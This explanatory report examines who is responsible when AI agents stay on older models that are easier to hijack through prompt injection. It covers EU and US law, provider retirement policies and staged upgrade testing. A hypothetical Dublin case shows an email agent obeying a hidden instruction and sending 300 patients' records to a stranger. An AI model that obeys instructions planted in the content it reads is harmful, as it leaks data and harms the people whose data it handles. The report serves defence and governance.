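The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires security updates for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, but usually not for models that run in the cloud. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), users must be able to run the software on their own side, for instance after downloading it. Software they only access remotely normally falls outside the act under non-binding European Commission guidance from July 2026.

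A downloadable agent is therefore likely to count as a product, but the API behind it probably doesn't. The act covers remote processing that a product needs only if the product's manufacturer developed it or had it developed. A small firm that builds an agent on Claude doesn't develop Claude, so the model service seems to fall outside this part of the definition. Larger cloud companies have separate security duties under another EU law, Directive 2022/2555.

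If the firm instead ships an open-weight model inside its app, the model looks much more like an ordinary software component, and the firm would have to deal with its vulnerabilities along with the rest of the product. Whether a tendency to obey hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability is open to interpretation, but the act defines the term broadly, to include any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

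Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and keep each security update available for at least ten years. They must also check third-party components, including free ones such as OpenClaw. If they find a vulnerability in one, they must tell its maintainers, fix the problem in their own product and share any fix they have developed.

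The act allows a manufacturer to fix only the latest version of its software if users of older versions can move to it free of charge, without paying to adapt their hardware or other software. AI providers don't have to meet this condition for a model that customers call through an API. Many would find it hard to meet, because customers often have to adapt and retest their agents to switch models.

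An update that changes a product's purpose or increases its cybersecurity risk can count as a "substantial modification", which legally requires the manufacturer to assess the product again. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the purpose doesn't count. Replacing a model could fit either description, because the new model may have new abilities as well as better resistance to attack.

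#### What applies already?

Most of the act, including the duty to supply security updates, applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and Jones Day (2026) notes that they also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that damage a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users.

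Most volunteers won't have to meet the manufacturer's duties. Orrick explains that people who contribute code without controlling releases aren't responsible for a project under the act, and that a donation link doesn't make a project commercial. An individual who publishes a free version falls outside the act.

A company or foundation that provides lasting support for free software meant for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward". The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. If a foundation supports OpenClaw in this way, it will need such a policy, but Article 24 does not specify which AI model the software should call.

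### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on new models and catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and they must also publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer doesn't have to publish another report to keep selling an unchanged older model.

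Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, whether they involve an old model or a new one. However, the law defines these incidents in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an ordinary leak of customer data wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to withdraw a superseded model or tell customers that its successor is safer.

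### Example: a leak of patient records

Suppose a four-person firm in Dublin launches an email agent for dental practices on 10 December 2026. The firm built the agent on OpenClaw and pinned it to Opus 4.6, which it calls through a cloud host. Ten days later, a practice receives an email with a hidden instruction, and the agent sends the names, phone numbers and treatment notes of 300 patients to a stranger.

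The most relevant law here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't mention AI models. The practice is the "controller" because it decides how to use its patients' data. The firm is a "processor" if it handles the data on the practice's behalf. Both have to protect the data with security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The practice normally has to report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours. It will probably have to tell the patients too, because the leak includes health information.

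Using Opus 4.6 wouldn't automatically break these rules. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was adequate.

The practice would rely on the firm for much of that proof, but some facts would count against the firm. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 was far easier to hijack than Opus 5. OpenClaw advised against using older models for untrusted inboxes and recommended sending untrusted Gmail messages to a separate reader agent with restricted tools and limits on which other agents it could contact. If the firm did none of this and had no record of testing a newer model, it would be hard to call its security adequate.

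The firm's position would be much stronger if it had blocked the agent from sending attachments to unknown addresses, and if it had tested Opus 5 and found that it misread appointment requests. Using an old model with tight permissions can be defensible. A regulator would probably care more about the agent's unrestricted access to patient records than about the model's release date.

The Product Liability Directive would offer the patients little, even though the agent went on sale after the rules took effect. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, privacy infringements don't trigger liability by themselves. A patient who suffered medically recognised psychological harm might have a claim, but one who was only angry about the leak would have to rely on the GDPR.

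The directive would also have been of little use to PocketOS after it lost its database, because PocketOS is a company and used the data for business.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the firm's duties depend on how it delivers the agent. If the practice installed the agent on its own computer, the firm is probably a manufacturer and should send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the leak. If the firm runs the agent on its own servers and the practice only logs in through a browser, the act probably doesn't apply.

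| Question | Answer | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice have to report the leak under the GDPR? | Yes, normally within 72 hours | Settled |
| Did the use of Opus 4.6 breach data security rules? | It depends on the agent's other protections | Interpretation |
| Can patients claim under the Product Liability Directive for loss of privacy alone? | No | Settled |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover the agent? | Probably, if the practice installed it; normally not if it only accesses it remotely | Based on non-binding guidance |
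| Is the leak a severe incident that the firm has to report under that act? | Probably, if the act covers the agent | Interpretation |
| Did Anthropic have to switch the firm to a newer model? | The AI Act contains no such duty | Settled |
| Could Anthropic share liability for a defective agent in a case with the right kind of damage? | Possibly | Interpretation |
| Are OpenClaw's maintainers liable under the Product Liability Directive? | No, if they supply it outside a commercial activity | Settled rule, but it depends on how the project earns money |

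The practice may also have a claim against the firm under their contract. The firm's chances of recovering anything it pays from the host or Anthropic depend on the terms it accepted, which a four-person company probably didn't negotiate.

### The case for making the provider responsible

The best argument for making the provider mainly responsible is that it can protect many people at once, as Railway did when it delayed deletions for all its customers. A provider could warn every account that calls a vulnerable model or stop serving it to agents that read untrusted mail. Waiting for deployers to act is much slower, since most of the projects in Kim's study migrated only after the shutdown.

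The provider also has information that deployers can't easily get. It has compared its models under thousands of attacks and can see which accounts on its own API still call the weaker model. It earns money from each of those requests. The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers of downloadable software responsible for fixing vulnerabilities for years after a sale, and it is hard to see why customers should get less protection because a model runs on the provider's own servers.

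The argument for making the provider responsible for updates is strongest for agents that nobody maintains, because their owners won't act on a duty they don't know they have. But the provider doesn't know how switching models would affect each agent. A rule that forced every customer onto the latest Opus model would have moved coding agents from Opus 4.7 to the more vulnerable Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

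### The case for making the deployer responsible

The deployer decides what the agent is allowed to do, and this often matters more than the model. It also knows what a switch would cost and what it would gain. An upgrade is worth making if

$$C < n\,(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})\,D$$

where $C$ is the cost of testing and switching, $n$ is the number of attacks the agent is likely to meet, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares that succeed against each model, and $D$ is the damage from one success.

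Suppose the switch would cost the Dublin firm €8,000, and the firm expects two attacks a year, each of which could cause €50,000 of damage. With the computer-use rates of 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 0.54% for Opus 5, the upgrade would prevent about €17,260 of expected damage a year and would clearly be worth the cost. If the agent could only draft replies for a receptionist to check, the damage per attack might be €5,000. The upgrade would then prevent about €1,726 of expected damage a year and take more than four years to pay for itself.

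Anthropic can estimate the success rates but not the rest of the formula. It can't distinguish these two agents by the model's name, so requiring the provider to switch everyone would make some customers pay for an upgrade they hardly need. The deployer can weigh the whole cost and also reduce $D$ without changing the model.

That is a convincing reason to hold the Dublin firm responsible, since it sells the agent, chose its permissions and can change the model for all its customers. It is much less convincing for a dentist who installed OpenClaw one weekend. The dentist could also change the model, but probably doesn't know the success rates or read release notes, and may not realise that the agent has a model setting. For people like that, a duty on the deployer will do little unless the provider or host also has to warn them.

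## What would shorten the lag, and at what cost?

Automatic upgrades by the host are the surest way to move an agent to a newer model when its owner does nothing, but they have broken working applications and can deliver a model that is already out of date. Removing an agent's riskiest permissions is quicker and works with any model, though the agent can then do less. Most other remedies depend on someone reading a warning or running a test, and no study appears to have measured how many days any of them saves.

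### Retiring models sooner or giving longer notice

A provider or host can end all use of a superseded model on its own service by retiring it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the date the German IT company withdraws Claude Opus 5, about ten weeks after the release of Opus 5.5.

Short notice causes outages. Among real moves made after a model was shut down, Kim's coders found signs of breakage in 63% of moves from Anthropic's models and 19% of moves from OpenAI's. OpenAI usually gives longer notice, though the two companies' customers may also differ.

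Longer notice gives deployers more time, but it also keeps the old model running if the announcement date stays the same. Suppose Anthropic had announced the retirement of Opus 4.6 on 16 April 2026, the day it released Opus 4.7. With 60 days' notice the model would have disappeared on 15 June, and with 180 days' notice on 13 October. Kim's regression, which fits actual retirements only loosely, predicts late shares of 86% and 54% for these periods. Late movers use the old model until the shutdown, so averaged over all agents they contribute

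$$0.86 \times 60 \approx 52 \text{ days} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.54 \times 180 \approx 97 \text{ days}$$

of exposure per agent. Early movers add some days in both cases, but with 60 days' notice the average can't exceed 60. The longer notice would spare 32 in every 100 agents a late move, while increasing the average time on the superseded model by at least 60%.

A provider can avoid much of this conflict by announcing a model's retirement date earlier instead of retiring the model later. Microsoft sets a retirement date for each generally available model at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and refuses extensions. A provider that set a nine-month lifespan at launch would give early adopters nine months' notice and still limit how long anyone could keep using the model.

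The disadvantage is that the provider has to choose the date before it knows how good the successor will be, and a successor can be easier to hijack, as Opus 4.8 was.

Early retirement also affects people who have no security problem to fix. Researchers can no longer repeat an experiment on the same model, and some users lose a model they like. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who suggested putting GPT-4o behind a $10,000 monthly subscription to see "how bad people need it".

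Customers might also respond by moving to open-weight models, which the original developer can't retire or screen. Few projects in Kim's data left their provider over a retirement, and those that reported breakage were no more likely to leave than the rest. About 16% added a second provider. Kim doesn't report how many chose open weights, but at least one large business has chosen them, as described below.

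### Warnings, filters and tool restrictions

Emails announcing a model's retirement don't always reach an agent's current owner. Kim recommends that providers also put a warning in the logs of their software libraries and in the header of each API response, the technical information sent with the reply. The warning would then reach the running application, and a framework could show it to the owner in chat.

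Such a warning takes little effort to add and doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but people may ignore it. Kim cites earlier research in which Java developers mostly ignored deprecation warnings in software libraries. A warning only about retirement also wouldn't have helped users of Opus 4.6, which had no deprecation notice in early December. To shorten the lag, the header would have to include the fact that a more resistant successor exists.

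A provider can protect agents that stay on older models by extending its service-level safeguards to those models. The benefit depends on the attack. On Opus 4.8, Anthropic's probes for detecting injected instructions helped much more against attacks in coding than in computer use. Agents in third-party frameworks would benefit only if Anthropic offered these probes through its API.

Adding a filter to an older model would use more computing, wrongly block more requests and change the model's behaviour for customers who pinned it to avoid such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. These degraded Claude's responses without any change to the API, and routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. A badly tested filter could disrupt pinned agents in the same way, so the provider would need to announce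 any new filter and let customers try it first.

A provider could also reserve risky tools, such as computer use, for newer models. It can enforce this for tools it runs itself, but the framework runs the function that sends a dental practice's email. To keep the old model from using functions like that, the provider would have to reject all of the model's tool calls, which would retire it for agents but keep it available for chat and research. There is no evidence yet on how well such a restriction would work, and some deployers would probably get around it by having the model write its tool calls as ordinary text.

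### How Microsoft upgrades deployments automatically

Anthropic leaves customers of a retired model with an error, whereas Microsoft can move them to a successor. On Microsoft Foundry, the company's AI hosting service, a customer's program calls a named deployment, and Microsoft can change the model behind that name. The policy, as Microsoft described it in May 2026, works as follows:

1. At launch, a generally available model gets a retirement date, normally 18 months later.
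2. After 12 months, Microsoft closes the model to new customers.
3. About 90 to 120 days before retirement, Microsoft names a replacement. It avoids choosing earlier because a better model might appear in the meantime.
4. At least 60 days before retirement, Microsoft notifies the owners of active deployments.
5. Microsoft upgrades standard deployments region by region on a published schedule, including in regions where the new model wasn't previously available.
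6. After retirement, any request to the old version returns an error.

Customers who pay for reserved capacity have to migrate by hand. The others can choose between three settings:

| Setting | When the model changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | When Microsoft makes a newer version the default | The agent changes before its owner has tested it |
| `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` | When the current version retires | The agent may stay on an old model for up to 18 months, then change suddenly |
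| `NoAutoUpgrade` | Never | The agent stops working at retirement |

Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Customers can switch back until the old version retires.

The upgrade of two GPT-4o snapshots in March 2026 shows both the strength and the drawback of this policy. Microsoft Q&A's *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers that it would make GPT-5.1 the replacement on 9 March and retire the snapshots on 31 March. Deployments with automatic upgrades would move to GPT-5.1 without any action by their owners.

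The change surprised some customers. Nijenhuis (2026), in *Sudden OpenAI errors on gpt-4o*, reported on 27 March that about 20% of his organisation's requests had been failing since 2 a.m. The new model rejected the `max_tokens` parameter, which limits the length of a reply. A Microsoft moderator explained that some requests were going to the new model and others still to the old one. Nijenhuis later wrote that the model had changed to GPT-5.1 "but we didn't notice".

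Kore.ai, which sells software for building agents, told affected customers in *Generative AI and LLM Updates* to replace the same parameter in their custom prompts. Those who had pinned a later GPT-4o snapshot did not have to change their prompts until October.

Microsoft's upgrade also left these applications on a superseded model, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4. Automatic upgrades limit how old an agent's model can get but don't keep it current, and Microsoft doesn't schedule them according to which version best resists prompt injection. Microsoft does reserve the right to retire a model with shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

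### Changes that frameworks could make

A framework can keep model names in one central registry, so a deployer changes a single entry instead of searching the code. In Kim's data, 26% of migrations changed the name in three or more files. Kim argues that a registry or a single environment setting would have reduced most migrations to a one-line change.

The evidence that this saves work is mixed. Projects that already routed requests through a separate layer changed a median of four files and added 20 lines, while those without one changed two files and added eight. The projects with a layer may have needed more changes because they were larger. They were also no more likely to upgrade on time, so even if a registry makes an upgrade easier, it doesn't give anyone a reason to start one.

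Updating the default for existing users would have a bigger effect, but a framework's developers would first need to know who wants the change. OpenClaw's saved model name doesn't show whether the user chose it carefully or accepted a suggestion. For users who accept the suggestion, OpenClaw could save the word "recommended", and its developers could change which model that refers to after testing each new one. Those users would get newer safeguards sooner, but they would also risk overnight changes in behaviour or price. People who deliberately pinned a model would keep it.

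Warnings are easier to add. OpenClaw's check for old models would be more useful if it had a list of release dates and known weaknesses. The framework could update that list along with its model catalogue.

The framework could restrict what old models do rather than ban them. For example, it could let Opus 4.6 summarise mail but not send it until the owner switches models or confirms each message. A false alarm would then inconvenience the owner without disabling the whole agent. Users can still remove the block because OpenClaw is open source, but anyone who does has at least noticed the problem.

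### Checking model names against retirement tables

Deployers can automate the search for outdated model names. Kim proposes a check that compares the model names in a project's code with the providers' retirement tables and stops the project from releasing new code if a shutdown is near. Kim says this would have prevented most of the late moves in the study, but did not test the claim. An abandoned project wouldn't benefit, because nobody releases new code for it.

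Microsoft publishes the dates in a machine-readable form, but its use of "Deprecated" is easy to misread. In its documentation, the word describes a model that existing customers can still use, while in the API it means the model has been retired and no longer works. The tables also don't always name a successor. In June 2026, Microsoft listed none for o3-pro or o4-mini.

Retirement tables do more to prevent outages than to shorten the lag. A check against Anthropic's table, for instance, could have passed Opus 4.6 in early December even though it had four successors. A check aimed at safety also needs each successor's release date and injection-test results.

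*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a fuller system for banks. It scans each agent's configuration for its model, tools and instructions, and checks providers' APIs for model changes. The highest-risk agents must pass prompt injection tests before they can run outside development. The researchers tested the design only in a simulation with 17 agents, which examined how one failure spreads to dependent agents and how to detect changes in an agent's reasoning. The simulation didn't measure whether anyone upgraded sooner.

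Central enforcement can also conflict with a host's automatic upgrades. Turbot's *Azure > AI Foundry > Deployment > Model Version* describes a control that resets a deployment to the version an organisation requires. Turbot warns that this control and Azure's automatic upgrades "will fight each other" unless the customer turns the upgrades off.

### Testing before an upgrade

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers treat a model update like any other risky software change. Deployers would first write a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for the application. They would then group test prompts by the kind of damage a failure could cause, run each prompt several times, and use a "compatibility gate" to compare each group's results with the contract. If any group fell short, they would revise the prompt or workflow, or use a fallback, and test again.

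In one example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all its structured output must have the right format, and none of its generated code may fail a security check. Separate thresholds matter because a better overall score could otherwise hide a new security fault.

The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable, but structured output changed more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python.

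These results show that the tests can find regressions, but not that the gate would make the right decision in a working product. The researchers used Claude's website, which doesn't reveal exact model versions, and chose their thresholds by intuition. Three to five runs can also miss a common fault. If a model fails a task 20% of the time, all five runs will succeed about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

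In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a model migration at their employer, Verint. The company's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. It used Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Verint has more than a dozen products that rely on language models, and says it faces such a migration roughly every 12 months.

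Their procedure has six steps:

1. Select models that pass internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
2. Drop those that can't produce the required format.
3. Count "I don't know" answers and compare correctness with the old model.
4. Drop models that are less correct, much slower or too quick to say "I don't know".
5. Check the style of the answers and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose models that together cover every region and function.

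The third step uses another AI model to mark the answers, and that marker makes mistakes. To measure them, three people judged a sample of 146 answers by hand. If the marker passes a share $T$ of correct answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, and correct and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance that an answer it passes is really correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{T}{T+F}$$

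On a public test, the best marker passed 88.3% of correct answers ($T = 0.883$) and 10% of wrong ones ($F = 0.100$), so a pass meant a 90% chance that the answer was correct. On Verint's own questions, it passed 90.5% of correct answers ($T = 0.905$) but also 37.5% of wrong ones ($F = 0.375$), so the chance was only 71%. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty, and for the uncertainty from small samples, when they compared the models.

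They chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most of the service and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for file processing. On Verint's questions, Qwen was an estimated 9.8 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Qwen but cost more and wasn't available in every region. Adapting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement.

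The study is good evidence that a careful company can replace a model without losing quality, but it provides no evidence on prompt injection because none of the reported tests included attacks. Verint's service answers questions from documents, so a hijacked answer could mislead somebody. An agent that sends email could do more damage, so the procedure needs an extra step for that kind of agent.

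### A staged upgrade of an email agent

Suppose the four-person firm in Dublin now serves 20 dental practices and wants to move its email agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. It first lists every place where the agent specifies a model, including fallbacks and scheduled jobs, and removes the temperature setting that newer Claude models reject. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) similarly advises customers to check the technical interface as well as the model's behaviour. The numbers below are illustrative.

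| Stage | What the firm does | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks, week 1 | Runs 60 typical messages 20 times each on both models | The format is always valid, no task's success rate falls by 20 points or more, and urgent messages always reach a person |
| Injection tests, week 1 | Runs 30 hostile messages 10 times each on both models, using invented patients | The new model never tries to send data out and obeys no more hidden instructions than the old one |
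| Silent trial, week 2 | Gives live messages to both models but lets only the old one act | Staff find the new model's drafts at least as good |
| Limited rollout, weeks 3 and 4 | Uses the new model at two practices, with approval for every outgoing message | No condition for reverting occurs |
| Full rollout, week 5 | Switches the other 18 practices | The firm keeps the old configuration until it is confident in the new one |

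The injection tests should use the same instructions, tools and reasoning settings as the live agent, because these can change the result as much as the model does. The firm should count every attempt to send data out, including those a permission check stops, because otherwise it would be testing the check instead of the model.

Zero successes in 300 attempts would still leave some doubt. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. But repeated runs of the same message give similar results, so the evidence may be closer to that from 30 independent attempts, which would raise the upper limit to about 10%. Attackers may also invent tricks that the firm didn't try.

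The limited rollout can reveal problems that the tests miss, such as an unusual mailbox. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises a similar example, in which a fictional retailer's limited rollout revealed delays that earlier tests had missed. The retailer moved part of its service back to the older model. A small rollout can still miss rare errors. If the new model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 messages on average and the two practices handle 1,000 in a fortnight, there is a 37% chance that none will appear in that time.

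The firm should decide beforehand what would make it revert:

- the agent tries to send patient data to an unapproved address, or deletes something without a request, even once
- more than 1% of tool calls fail
- staff correct clearly more drafts than they did with the old model
- the cost per message doubles

Reverting to Opus 4.6 also brings back its weaker resistance to attack. If the new model fails on quality, the firm could return to the old one but keep the approval prompts on while it fixes the problem. It also has to start the upgrade early enough that it can still revert before the host retires the old model.

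At the two models' list prices, the 3,000 test runs would cost about $170, assuming 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per run. Writing the tests and marking the replies would probably cost far more in staff time. The procedure also adds about four weeks to the lag, during which 18 practices stay on the older model. The firm can reduce the risk in the meantime by turning on approval prompts for everyone on the first day.

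### When the model can't be changed

Some deployers can't upgrade, perhaps because their tool doesn't offer a newer model or a study requires the same version throughout. They can still limit what a successful attack achieves. To leak patient records, an email agent has to receive the attacker's instructions, have access to the records and be able to send them out. Reliably removing any one of these prevents that leak, however easily an attacker can mislead the model.

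OpenClaw's order for dealing with security findings reflects this approach. Agents that have tools and that anyone can message come first. OpenClaw tells their owners to restrict access, then tighten tool permissions and sandboxing. Model choice comes sixth, after problems such as public network exposure and untrusted plugins.

OpenClaw also advises owners to turn off web search, page fetching and browser control unless the agent needs them, and to keep passwords out of prompts. Owners can list the web addresses from which the agent may load files, but OpenClaw treats an empty list as no restriction. To block every address, an owner has to turn off loading from web addresses separately.

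These limits take effect immediately and don't require the owner to retest a new model, but some attacks would still work. An agent that can message only existing patients could still send one patient's notes to another. If it can change the calendar, a hidden instruction could make it cancel the day's appointments without sending any data out.

The agent also becomes less useful. If it only drafts replies, a receptionist who takes 20 seconds to check each of 200 daily messages spends about 67 minutes a day on approvals. The receptionist may start approving messages without reading them, especially if nearly all are harmless. The practice could let the agent send fixed appointment confirmations on its own and require approval only for free text, attachments and new recipients.
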